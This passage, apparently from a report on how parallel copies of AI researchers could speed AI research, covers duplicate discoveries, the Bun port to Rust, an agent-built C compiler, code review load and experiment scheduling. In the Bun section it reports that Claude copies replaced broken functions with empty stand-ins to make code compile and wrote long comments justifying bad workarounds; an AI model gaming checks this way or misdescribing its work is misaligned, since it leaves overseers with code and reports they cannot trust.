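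Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a similar figure in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These researchers normally submit each finished structure to a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams had been working on the same protein without knowing each other's results, which happened for 2.9 percent of proteins.

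Other methods give different rates. Clancy calculates that at most about 0.02 percent of successful US patent applications led to a formal dispute over who invented something first. Bikard developed an algorithm to find "idea twins", which Clancy describes as pairs of papers that later authors often cite in the same parentheses. The algorithm found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million medical and biological papers. Many twins appeared back to back in the same journal issue, which suggests they are real. But the algorithm can find only papers with at least five citations, so it can't measure the rate for ordinary work.

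In the Poisson model, a rate of 3 percent corresponds to a μ of about 0.06. Thirty times as many attempts would then yield about 14 times as many distinct ideas, equivalent to a parallelization exponent λ of about 0.8. If μ started at 1, the same increase would yield only 1.6 times as many.

However, it would be a mistake to use a single average for all ideas, because more researchers work on the ones that look important. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers about proteins that several teams had solved received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the others.

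Suppose researchers discover each of 100 popular ideas three times on average, and each of 900 obscure ones 0.05 times. They would find about 95 of the popular ideas and 44 of the obscure ones. With thirty times as many attempts, divided in the same way, they would find all 100 popular ideas and about 700 obscure ones. Counting repeats, about 87 percent of the discoveries would be of popular ideas, but they would add only five popular ideas to the original 95. Most of the benefit of extra copies would come from ideas that few people consider promising. Clancy argues that some of these turn out to be important, and that they are the ones most likely to go undiscovered for decades.

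### Cases in machine learning

Machine learning researchers usually post preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed) on public servers that record the date, so some shared discoveries can be dated to the day.

A variational autoencoder is a model that learns to compress data into a few random variables and to generate new data from them. Training one requires working out how changes to the parameters affect the output, which was difficult because a random step came in between. The solution was to draw random numbers from a fixed distribution and then shift and scale them by adjustable amounts. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling of the University of Amsterdam posted this method on December 20, 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra of DeepMind posted their version on January 16, 2014. Kingma and Welling later added a note to their paper saying that the other group had worked independently.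 Both groups were combining autoencoders with existing methods for approximating probabilities.

This method worked for continuous quantities but not for choices between categories, such as which word comes next. Two groups extended it to categories by replacing the discrete choice with a smooth approximation, and both used the same kind of random noise. Chris Maddison and colleagues posted theirs as the "Concrete distribution" on November 2, 2016, and Eric Jang and colleagues posted theirs as "Gumbel-softmax" the next day. Both groups were submitting to a conference with a deadline that week, so their papers would have appeared close together even if one group had the idea months before the other.

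In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them all at once, which is faster than having the large model write them one by one. A rule for rejecting drafted tokens keeps the output probabilities the same as the large model's own. Google Research posted this method on November 30, 2022, and DeepMind on February 2, 2023. DeepMind's paper says that the two projects were concurrent and independent, with the same core idea. Both groups could build on a 2018 method from Google that also guessed several tokens, then checked them.

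Alphabet owned both Google Research and DeepMind, and both groups behind the 2016 discovery also included people from Alphabet's laboratories. Common ownership evidently wasn't enough to prevent duplication.

Backpropagation took much longer to spread. It finds how each parameter affects a model's error by working backward through the model's calculations. Engineers in control theory used related methods in the early 1960s. Seppo Linnainmaa published the general technique in 1970 as a way to study rounding errors, with no connection to neural networks. Paul Werbos discussed it in his 1974 doctoral thesis, and David Parker and Yann LeCun each described a version for neural networks in 1985. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986. Most of these people worked in different fields and had little reason to read one another's papers.

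A more recent case involves models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1, in September 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, but did not publish the details. On January 20, 2025, two Chinese companies released similar models: DeepSeek released R1, and Moonshot AI released Kimi k1.5. Both companies reported that rewarding models mainly for correct final answers worked well, without more elaborate methods such as searching a tree of possible steps.

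### From coincidences to redundancy

The Poisson model assumes that discoveries are independent, but OpenAI's release gave every competitor the same problem at the same time, along with evidence that it had a solution. The 2016 discovery also followed from an obvious gap in a popular method. Shared tools and papers can make an idea easy to find for a few months, when almost nobody could have found it in the years before. The rate of duplication during those months is weak evidence of the rate at other times.

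Counts also depend on how similar two discoveries have to be to count as the same one. In February 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI posted papers two days apart on letting a model attend to selected blocks of a long text instead of all of it. Their methods differ enough that somebody might use one and not the other, so calling them duplicates would overstate the wasted effort. Backpropagation could have had from two to seven or more discoverers, depending on whether the discovery was the calculation or its use in training neural networks.

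Abandoned projects bias the count the other way, because a researcher who learns that somebody else has the result may never publish. This seems to be a small problem for finished work. In a 2023 draft of their study, Hill and Stein report that teams who lost a race were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, the version published in 2025, reports that the losing teams received 21 percent fewer citations. But those teams had already solved their protein structures. People who learn halfway through a project that they are too late have more reason to stop, and if they do, there is no paper to count.

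Duplicated failures are even harder to see. Merton (1963) points out in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that we usually don't know how many other people worked on the same problem without solving it. If only one attempt in twenty succeeds, a count of discoveries misses 95 percent of the attempts, many of which may have failed for the same reason.

Merton also objects to treating every second discovery as waste. A second discovery makes the result more likely to be right and more likely to attract attention, though people sometimes make the same mistake independently. The second paper on speculative decoding, from DeepMind, did both. Google had tested the method on a model with 11 billion parameters, and DeepMind obtained a similar speedup on one with 70 billion.

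Merton suggests looking for the best amount of redundancy, beyond which more attempts would hardly raise the chance of a solution. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success and attempts fail independently, ten attempts have an 89 percent chance of producing at least one solution. Ten more raise this to 99 percent. The second ten would be well worth the computing for a problem that blocks all other work, but not for a minor improvement. Merton similarly allows that duplication may be wasteful on routine problems but not on basic ones.

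### A count from preprint dates

Famous cases can't show how often simultaneous discovery happens in machine learning, and no systematic count is widely known. Preprint servers would make one feasible. Researchers could draw 500 papers at random from one year and have a program find the most similar papers posted within six months before or after each. Experts would then use a written rule to decide whether the main results were the same. If the true rate were 3 percent, a sample of 500 would usually give an estimate between 1.5 and 4.5 percent.

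The experts are necessary because a program alone would find too many false matches. 10,000 papers form about 50 million pairs. If the program wrongly matched one pair in 100,000, it would report 500 false pairs, but if 3 percent of the papers truly had a match, there would be only about 150 real pairs.

Researchers would also have to check what each group knew about the others' work. They could compare the first versions of the papers, since authors often add citations later, and look for statements about concurrent work. Posting dates show only when people finished, so researchers could ask them in a short survey when they had the idea and whether they had recently dropped a project because of someone else's paper. Repeating the count with windows of one, three and twelve months would show whether matches cluster around new tools and conference deadlines.

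### Copies of one model

A rate of 3 percent for human researchers probably understates how often copies of one model would duplicate each other's work. People have different training, equipment and tastes, and they have careers to protect, so many avoid crowded problems. Copies have fewer reasons to spread out. The ideas that Si and colleagues sampled averaged about 20 finds per distinct idea, compared with about 1.03 in structural biology. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a short proposal is far easier to repeat than a finished project, but the difference is very large.

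Human researchers usually learn about competing work only when somebody publishes it. Copies of an AI system could record their plans in a shared log before starting. Suppose each project takes 100 hours and copies start at random times. If they share only finished results, two copies can duplicate each other's work whenever they start the same project within 100 hours of each other. Even if they log their plans up to an hour after starting, that window shrinks to one hour, which would prevent about 99 percent of the duplication. The log can also include failures, which people rarely publish.

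This calculation assumes that copies can recognize the same idea in different words and then choose different alternatives. If a hundred copies read the log at the same moment and see that the most obvious idea is taken, they may all turn to the second most obvious one. Assigning projects centrally would avoid this.

Evidence from human inventors suggests a smaller benefit. When the US patent office began publishing applications after 18 months instead of when it granted the patent, the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by only 5 to 15 percent, according to a study Clancy cites. But 18 months is a long delay and patents are hard to search, so a log that copies read every hour could work much better.

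Sharing everything may also reduce variety. Clancy describes how, after the First World War cut scientists in the Allied countries off from those in Germany and its allies, the titles of the two sides' papers became less alike each year until the war ended. A laboratory could use this effect by letting copies share their logs only within separate groups, much like the islands in AlphaEvolve-style searches, but this would lead to more exact repeats.

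A laboratory can also decide how much duplication it wants, which a scientific community can't easily do. Hill and Stein argue in *Race to the Bottom* that scientists rush the most promising projects for fear that someone else will publish first. Stein (2021) reports that the protein structures from these projects are of lower quality, but that the effect is weaker among scientists whose jobs depend less on being first. Copies of a model don't need credit for their discoveries, unless their training rewards them for it. The laboratory can therefore stop a second copy that is repeating a routine result, or let it finish when an independent check is worth the compute.

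## Writing and optimizing code

Once a laboratory has decided what to build, it can avoid most duplicated work by giving each copy a different part of the program. The time this saves depends on how easily the program can be divided into independent parts, which differs between new prototypes, performance tuning and large, well-specified builds. A build is well specified if people can state the program's correct behavior in advance, as when they translate existing software into another programming language.

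### What makes a program easy to split

Copies can work on separate parts of a program if somebody has fixed the interfaces, the rules for how one part calls another. For example, one copy can rewrite the part of a training program that loads the data while another rewrites the part that adjusts the model, as long as both know what format the data will have. If the format changes halfway through, both have to stop.

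Each copy also needs tests that check only its own part. A test that trains a whole model fails when any part is broken, so a copy can't tell from the failure which part is at fault.

Copies can also conflict by editing the same files. Suppose each copy edits five files at random out of 1,000. Among 16 copies, about three of the 120 pairs will have edited a file in common, and among 64 copies, about 50 of the 2,016 pairs will. If every copy also has to edit one central settings file, all the pairs will conflict.

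### Moving Bun to another language

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, the program he created to run JavaScript code, from the language Zig to Rust in May 2026. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory mistakes that kept causing crashes in the old version. That version had 535,496 lines, and the port took 11 days. Sumner supervised about 50 workflows, which are scripts that hand out tasks to copies of Claude and check the results. Up to 64 copies ran at once, and the work cost around $165,000 at the prices outside customers pay. He thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

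Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used, but the result is in public use. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found the names of 563 Rust files inside the copy of Claude Code on his computer.

Before any translation began, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude deciding how common Zig patterns should look in Rust. Copies of Claude then worked out when the program could safely free each piece of memory and recorded the answers in a table. Without these two documents, 64 copies might have answered the same questions in different ways.

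Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. About two minutes later, copies in the same folder were undoing one another's work with commands that affected every copy's files. The disk was too small to give each copy its own folder, so he set up four folders with 16 copies in each and banned those commands.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that writing the code took about two days. None of the code worked at that point. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the copies divided among themselves. They then had to get the program to start before they could run the tests. Most of the 11 days therefore went to making the code work, in stages that had to be done in order.

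The existing tests made this possible. They are written in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version without changes. They made over a million separate checks on each of three main platforms. They also made the work easy to split, since each failing test file could go to a different copy. After the first full run, 972 test files were failing, and two days later only 23 were. A laboratory that wanted a similar program but had no such tests would have to write them first, and deciding what they should check could take longer than the port did.

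Even so, the port introduced 19 known faults that the tests missed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Copies that follow the same guide are likely to make the same mistake everywhere, and reviewers running on the same model may overlook it. When Sumner asked the copies to get everything to compile, they also took the instruction too literally and replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins.

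In addition to the Bun case, Anthropic reports that its developers, working individually, migrated 10 code packages in a month, each with tens to hundreds of thousands of lines.

### Writing a compiler from scratch

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, gave agents a harder job that had no old version to translate. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler for the language C without internet access. Each agent had its own copy of the code and claimed a task by adding a small file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the second had to pick another. Agents merged their own changes, which often conflicted, but they could usually resolve the conflicts.

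After two weeks and just under $20,000, the agents had written a 100,000-line compiler. It could build Linux for three families of chips and passed 99 percent of the tests in most compiler test suites.

The work was easy to divide while many tests were failing for different reasons. Once nearly all the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. But compiling the Linux kernel was one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so running 16 agents didn't help.

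Carlini divided the work again using GCC, an established C compiler. A new test script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and only the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then worked, the bug wasn't in those remaining files. If it failed, the agent could compile more of them with GCC until it found the one responsible.

Suppose the kernel has 10,000 files and the new compiler mishandles 20 of them. An agent that tests 500 random files will have one bad file on average, and two agents will share a bad file only about 5 percent of the time. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, so the agents also had to search for pairs. Laboratories can use the same method on a new training program if they have a slow version that they trust.

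Merging got harder as the compiler grew. New features often broke old ones, and Carlini had to add automatic tests to catch this. Agents also kept rewriting functions that already existed, so he assigned one agent to remove duplicates. The compiler expert Chris Lattner concluded from the code that design matters more as AI automates implementation (Willison, 2026, *The Claude C Compiler*).

### Making code faster

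Carlini's compiler produced slower programs than GCC does with all its optimizations turned off, although one of the 16 agents had the job of making the compiled code efficient. This is only weak evidence that tuning is hard, because a single agent was assigned to it and newer models may do better. In METR's speedrun, agents found real improvements, and small changes are easy to test side by side.

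The gains don't always add up, though. Suppose each step of a training run takes 100 milliseconds, 20 of them spent waiting for data. One copy removes the wait by loading the data earlier, and another by compressing it. Each change saves 20 percent on its own, but both together also save only 20 percent. Somebody has to time the changes together, and after each big gain a different part of the program becomes the slowest.

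Some tuning also depends on a design decision made before any small changes. One of Owen's participants described working out a chip's undocumented design to write faster code for it, and looking for an abstraction that suited both the chip and deep learning. Copies can try a thousand variations on a design much more easily than they can divide up the reasoning that leads to a new one.

### Prototypes and hidden mistakes

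A single prototype is usually too small to split, because one copy could finish it in the time it takes to explain the pieces to three. But researchers often want several related prototypes, and copies can write one each. Another of Owen's participants, for example, spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, in which a model uses only part of its input at a time.

It is harder to know whether a prototype is right. As one participant asked, if an agent reports that a new method failed, was the method bad or did the agent make a mistake? A laboratory could have two copies of the agent write the same prototype separately and compare the results. If each has a 20 percent chance of a hidden error, and the errors are independent, both will be wrong only 4 percent of the time. Copies of one model probably misread the same instructions in the same way, so the true figure is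 likely higher.

### Who reads all the code

Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that someone else reviews before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. Part of that rise was company-wide, and the main estimate is that AI itself increased pull requests by a factor of about 1.5.

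The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Because there were more pull requests, the number of reviews with human comments still grew about 1.7 times, slightly more than the number of reviewers. Most of the additional pull requests went to automated review or were approved without comment.

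Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterward. That is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues point out that this measure would not capture slower damage, such as code becoming hard to maintain. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in newer repositories (collections of code) and by a statistically insignificant 12 percent in older ones. This may be because older code has more hidden connections between its parts, but the newer repositories also used more modern tools.

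Open-source AI projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at code from 224 organizations and found that someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The review rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears after weighting by contributor. The rate was below 30 percent for people running fleets of agents. Their rate was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so the agents can't explain the whole difference.

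Code review can be done in parallel, since a thousand reviewers can read a thousand changes at once. It becomes a bottleneck because a laboratory has few people and wants them to do the reading. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews. Sumner went further by having two copies of Claude review every change, while he read only part of the code himself. That removes the queue but leaves fewer copies to write code. To fix compiler errors, 64 copies worked in 16 groups of four, each with one copy making fixes, two looking for faults and one applying corrections.

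### More code than releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers to measure how AI tools affected output, from writing code to releasing it. With all the AI tools they studied, the number of commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180 percent, projects by 50 percent, and releases by only 30 percent. Agents that work alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741 percent but releases by only 20 percent.

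They explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, came out at 0.25. If the two count equally at the start, one stage of such a model looks like this:

output = (½ × A^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

Here A is the work arriving from the previous stage and H is human effort, both equal to 1 before AI. Doubling A raises output by 21 percent, and an unlimited A raises it by only 26 percent. Once A has doubled, more copies would hardly help unless they could also take over some of the human effort.

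Releases are an imperfect guide to research, because a prototype has served its purpose once it has run, even if nobody else uses it. The figures probably apply better to training code shared across a laboratory, where a mistake affects everyone's experiments.

### Notes in place of memory

Two of Owen's participants worried about losing the understanding that comes from writing code themselves. Copies can also lose it when one takes over from another. Carlini's agents started each session with no memory of earlier ones and spent a lot of time getting oriented, so he had them keep detailed progress notes. When stuck on a bug, they often listed the approaches that had failed. The notes worked well enough to connect nearly 2,000 sessions.

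However, a note is useful only if somebody acts on it. During the Bun port, a copy set a limit to 64 and added a comment calling it a placeholder until a later phase. Nobody replaced it, and some users' projects later exceeded the resulting limit on file names. A person who had chosen that number might have remembered to change it, but might also have forgotten.

Mistakes can also spread through notes. Some of Sumner's copies had been writing long comments to justify bad workarounds. He gave his reviewing copies only the changed code, so that they would look for faults instead of accepting the author's reasoning. A laboratory could keep full logs for later debugging but hide them from reviewers.

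An experiment could help answer the open question of whether logs can fully replace the experience of writing the code. Researchers could plant faults in finished prototypes, then compare how quickly the original copy, a new copy with the original's log, and a new copy without the log find them. Logs probably matter most for prototypes, because in a port, a copy can check the old program to see what the code should do.

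### Ratings

| Measure | New prototypes | Large, well-specified builds | Performance tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial depth | High | Low | Medium |
| Independence of attempts | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Ease of checking | Low | High | High |
| Merge cost | Low | Medium | Medium |

A prototype has high serial depth because one copy has to write, run and fix it in turn. Large builds narrowly rate low. The Bun port took 16 groups 11 days. If every group had been busy throughout, a single group would have needed 176 days, and 11 days is about 6 percent of that. The groups were not always busy, so the true share was higher. Tuning rates medium because copies can test small changes at the same time, but a new design has to come first.

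Independence is medium for all three, since copies can take different tasks but tend to misunderstand the same things and use the same known tricks. Checking is hard for prototypes because nobody knows in advance what the right result is. The high rating for builds assumes good tests, and would fall to medium if a person had to read every change. The high rating for tuning assumes that somebody repeats the timings and checks that the faster code still gives correct results.

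Prototypes are easy to merge because most stand alone and labs throw many away. Builds are rated medium for merge difficulty because their parts can conflict even when each passes its own tests. Tuning is also rated medium because the gains from separate changes can overlap.

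## Running experiments

After a copy of an AI researcher writes an experiment, it has to wait for the experiment to run. The wait depends on how many chips the laboratory has and how long a single training run takes, and adding more copies changes neither.

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, had one agent design an image-recognition model on a shared computing cluster. It tried about 100 changes over ten weeks, one at a time, and spent around 90 percent of that time waiting in the queue or waiting for training to finish. Even if the agent's thinking had taken no time, the project would still have taken about nine weeks. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), which followed agents on five benchmarks, training and grading took between 35 and 95 percent of the time. According to *AgentJet* (2026), a single reinforcement learning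 experiment often lasts more than ten hours and sometimes several days.

Waiting for chips doesn't always limit research quality. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents write 117 computer science papers. The agents spent most of their time on experiments, but the researchers ruled out computing as the bottleneck after repeating the chip-intensive topics on a faster chip. The bigger problems were that experiments were too small, left out parts of the plan, or produced results that did not match the paper.

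### Why a training run takes months

Each step of a training run adjusts the model produced by the previous step, so the steps have to run in order however many chips are available. Within each step, the data also has to pass through the model's layers in order, and the corrections then pass back through them. Multiple chips can still share the arithmetic inside each layer.

Larger batches can shorten the run because each step then does more. Doubling the batch size gives the chips twice as much to do at the same time, and ideally halves the number of steps. But each adjustment is based on an average over the batch, and beyond some size, extra examples hardly change the average. Researchers at OpenAI described this in 2018 with a formula:

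(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

Here S is the number of steps and E the amount of data needed to reach a given error, and S_min and E_min are their lowest possible values. At the critical batch size, S and E are both twice their minimums. With a batch ten times larger, the run needs 1.1 times the minimum number of steps but 11 times the minimum data. That is 45 percent fewer steps and 5.5 times as much computing as at the critical batch size.

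The exact numbers depend on the training method. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) found that the formula fails under a newer schedule for changing the learning rate during a run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that the critical size starts near zero, rises quickly during training and then levels off. By starting with small batches and enlarging them, the researchers trained a billion-parameter model in 43 percent fewer steps than the original run, with a slightly better result.

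Training runs on more data can use larger batches, but the batch size can't grow as fast as the data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses an estimate that the critical batch size grows as the amount of data to the power of 0.47. With ten times as much data, the batch can be about three times as large, so the run needs 3.4 times as many steps.

Chips also have to exchange results during every step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated that with the technology of the time, this exchange would start to leave chips idle in three-month runs of more than about 10^28 arithmetic operations, 100 times the largest run up to then. Runs of more than about 10^31 operations would be impossible to finish in three months. Faster networks, larger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers could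 raise these limits.

A laboratory could instead train for longer, and Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a run that starts later can use better methods and chips. Suppose a laboratory starts a run T years before a fixed deadline. If methods and chips together improve exponentially at a rate g per year, the useful computing it gets is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI's figures are a threefold improvement in algorithms and a 1.35-fold improvement in chips per year, which make g about 1.4 and the best length 8.6 months. If AI researchers raised the improvement in algorithms to ninefold a year, the best length would fall to under five months.

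### Choosing tests together or one by one

Since a single run is hard to shorten, laboratories save time mainly by doing many runs at once. The drawback is that they have to choose the runs before seeing any of the results.

Grid search tries every combination of a few values of each setting, while random search picks values at random. Both can run entirely in parallel. With 16 tests of two settings, grid search tries only four different values of each, while random search tries 16, which is an advantage if only one of the settings matters.

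Bayesian optimization uses the results so far to predict how well untried settings would do, estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and uses both to pick the next test. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) gave several methods 24 hours on one chip to improve a small language model, with five minutes per test. Random search reduced the model's error from about 0.991 bits per byte to 0.987, and three methods that learn from earlier results reduced it to between 0.977 and 0.979. Learning helped avoid crashes. Random search ran out of memory in 56 percent of its tests, compared with 11 percent for the best of the three.

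Successive halving starts many runs together and repeatedly stops the worse half. Suppose 16 runs would each take 16 hours on one chip, and the laboratory halves the number of runs after one, two, four and eight hours. This uses 48 chip-hours instead of 256, but the experiment takes just as long because the last run still needs 16 hours. The method can also discard a run that would have improved late.

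A simple search illustrates the disadvantage of choosing several tests at once. Suppose a researcher wants to find the highest learning rate at which training stays stable, and each test gives a clear yes or no.

| Plan for 16 tests | Rounds of waiting | Share of the range still in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1 | 1/17 |
| Four rounds of four | 4 | 1/625 |
| One by one | 16 | 1/65,536 |

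Few researchers need a learning rate that exact. Four tests in sequence would narrow the range to a sixteenth, about as much as 16 tests at once. Running the tests together therefore uses four times as many chip-hours but takes a quarter of the time, which is often worthwhile. If the 16 tests are of unrelated ideas, running them together wastes no chip-hours, because no result would have changed the choice of the others.

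Researchers can also keep chips busy without choosing every experiment in advance. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues' *AIRA2* (2026), a research system from Meta, uses all the results so far to choose a new experiment whenever one of its eight chips becomes free. Each choice lacks only the results of the seven experiments still running, which matters little after the first hundred. Eight chips ran about eight times as many experiments as one. An agent that waits for each result on one chip can try only about 1 to 20 candidates a day when training is slow.

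Agents don't always manage parallel runs well. When *ResearchGym* (2026) let agents launch several runs at once, they spent their time fixing coordination problems and got worse results than with sequential runs. Safdar and Saadeldin avoided parallel runs so that they could tell what each change had done and diagnose failures more easily. Parallel runs that each change one thing from the same starting point would also show what each change did, but somebody would then have to test the changes together.

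### One agent with 16 chips

In a 2026 trial, Claude Code had far more chips for autoresearch, Karpathy's program in which an agent repeatedly edits a training script and keeps the changes that help. Over about eight hours, it submitted around 910 five-minute experiments on 16 chips, and about 700 gave valid results. The model's error fell from 1.003 to 0.974 bits per byte. SkyPilot, which reports the trial, has an interest in the result because it makes the software that Claude Code used to manage the chips.

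The agent typically tested 10 to 13 variations at a time. In one wave, it tried six model widths, saw that wider was better, and chose a width that helped more than any earlier change to the settings. Progress then slowed. The first 200 or so experiments lowered the error by 0.022, while the last 200 hardly lowered it.

SkyPilot says the agent reached its best result nine times as fast as with one chip, in 8 hours instead of 72, but SkyPilot only simulated the one-chip case. At 10 experiments an hour, 700 experiments would take about 72 hours, so SkyPilot seems to have assumed that an agent choosing one experiment at a time would also need about 700.

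Ferreira and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 edit the same kind of script one test at a time, and it reached 0.977 within about 300 tests and 24 hours. SkyPilot's agent took about 420 tests to reach 0.977, or less than five hours at its reported rate. Choosing tests in waves may therefore have required about 40 percent more tests but only a fifth of the time. The two setups had different chips and starting errors, so the comparison is rough.

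One agent was enough to keep all 16 chips busy. Claude would have cost about $9, compared with about $260 for the chips. More copies of the agent might have suggested better experiments, but they couldn't have run many more.

### Thirty fast copies of every employee

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (March 2025), by the research organization Forethought, reports interviews held in March 2024 with five current or former researchers from leading AI companies. Forethought asked them what a huge increase in research labor would do when chips are limited. They imagined a company where 30 AI copies replaced each employee. Each copy had the employee's skills but thought 30 times as fast, so the company had 900 times as much labor. It had enough extra computing to run the copies, but its computing for experiments kept growing at the usual rate.

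Most of the researchers named experiment runtime as the main limit. One said researchers already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. Forethought summarizes their guesses as progress 2 to 20 times faster, though one researcher guessed that the near term would bring three years of progress in two, which is only 1.5 times faster.

| Researcher | Speed of one past project | Overall progress | Gain from better-designed experiments |
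|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 10 years' worth in 4 to 5 | 15% |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years' worth in 1.5 | Less than from fixing all bugs |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps far more | 60 years' worth in 3 | 2 to 4 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 years' worth in 3 to 4 | 2 to 5 times |
| 5 | No estimate | 10 years' worth in 1 to 2 | 10 to 15% |

The last column covers the experimental part of a project, and the researchers disagreed strongly about it. Those who expected small gains thought that competent people already choose experiments nearly as well as anyone could. One argued that random variation in results limits how well anyone can choose, and that past experiments are a poor guide to what to try next. Among those who expected larger gains, one suggested that AI systems could read the entire research literature, which no person can do. Another thought that a few experiments produce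 most of the value, so better selection could pick those more often.

Safdar and Saadeldin's results support the idea that a few experiments produce most of the value, since a single early change produced about 80 percent of their agent's gain on its first dataset. But that doesn't settle the disagreement, which depends on whether anyone can recognize such experiments beforehand. If one experiment in twenty produces half the progress, a laboratory that could pick those out could make half the progress with a twentieth of the runs, while one that couldn't would have to run the other nineteen too.

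The researchers were just as divided about assigning people and chips to better projects. One expected this to speed up a whole project by 5 percent, and another by 10 to 100 times. They generally expected larger speedups for small experiments than for large ones, because writing the code is often the slowest part of a small experiment. One warned that copies might "create more work for each other", for example by reviewing one another's code.

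Forethought found the five interviewees through its own professional contacts and thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fast progress. The interviews took place before agents could do much research. The scenario also combines 30 copies with 30 times the speed, so the guesses don't show how much the copies alone would contribute.

### When small runs mislead

How far extra labor can make up for scarce computing depends largely on how well small runs predict large ones, according to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

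*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a fairly high error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By extrapolation, the gap was about 77 times at the computing budgets of 2017. A laboratory that ran only the smallest test would have seen that the Transformer was better, but not how much its advantage would grow.

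Other ideas might look worse in small runs. Suppose a new design is half as efficient as the standard one in a small run, and its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in computing. It would match the standard design at ten times the computing and be four times as efficient at a thousand times, but a laboratory that rejected it after the small run would never find out. One of Forethought's interviewees gave the example of training on human feedback, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2.

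Testing an idea at several sizes shows researchers whether its advantage grows with size, but extrapolation can still go wrong. In 2020, researchers published a rule for dividing computing between larger models and more data. It worked well at the sizes they tested, but called for too little data at larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting the rule was worth a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets.

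Many improvements found in small runs carry over to large ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains from a group of Transformer refinements made after 2017, and from the choice between two common rules for adjusting parameters, hardly depended on size. Copies could test changes like these in small runs. But the switch to Transformers and the corrected data rule, whose gains do depend on size, account for 88 percent of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. That figure is uncertain because their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, and extrapolating to 2023 magnifies small errors in the measured trend.

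Even small differences in training can change which option performs best. In SkyPilot's trial, one learning-rate setting sometimes did better on the slower chips but always did worse on the faster ones. The faster chips completed about 9 percent more steps in five minutes. The agent therefore screened ideas on the slower chips and retested the best on the faster ones.

### Ratings

| Measure | Many small runs | One large run |
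|---|---|---|
| Serial depth | Low | High |
| Independence of attempts | Medium | Low |
| Ease of checking | Medium | High |
| Merge cost | Medium | Low |

The low serial depth rating for small runs assumes unlimited chips as well as unlimited copies. With 16 chips, SkyPilot took about 11 percent of its estimated one-chip time, and more chips would probably bring that below 10 percent. A large run rates high because its steps must happen in order, however many copies monitor it.

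Small runs rate medium on independence because they can test different things, but may all mislead in the same way if the result changes with size. A second large run with the same design would mostly repeat the first, including its mistakes. Small runs also rate medium on checking because a script can rank them in seconds, but the ranking may not hold for a large model. A finished large model can be tested directly, but finding out which change helped would take another large run.

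Merging the results of small runs is harder than picking the best result because their gains overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of 7.9 times from changes whose separate gains multiply to 21.7 times. A large run produces only one model, so there is nothing to merge.

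## Diagnosing failed training runs

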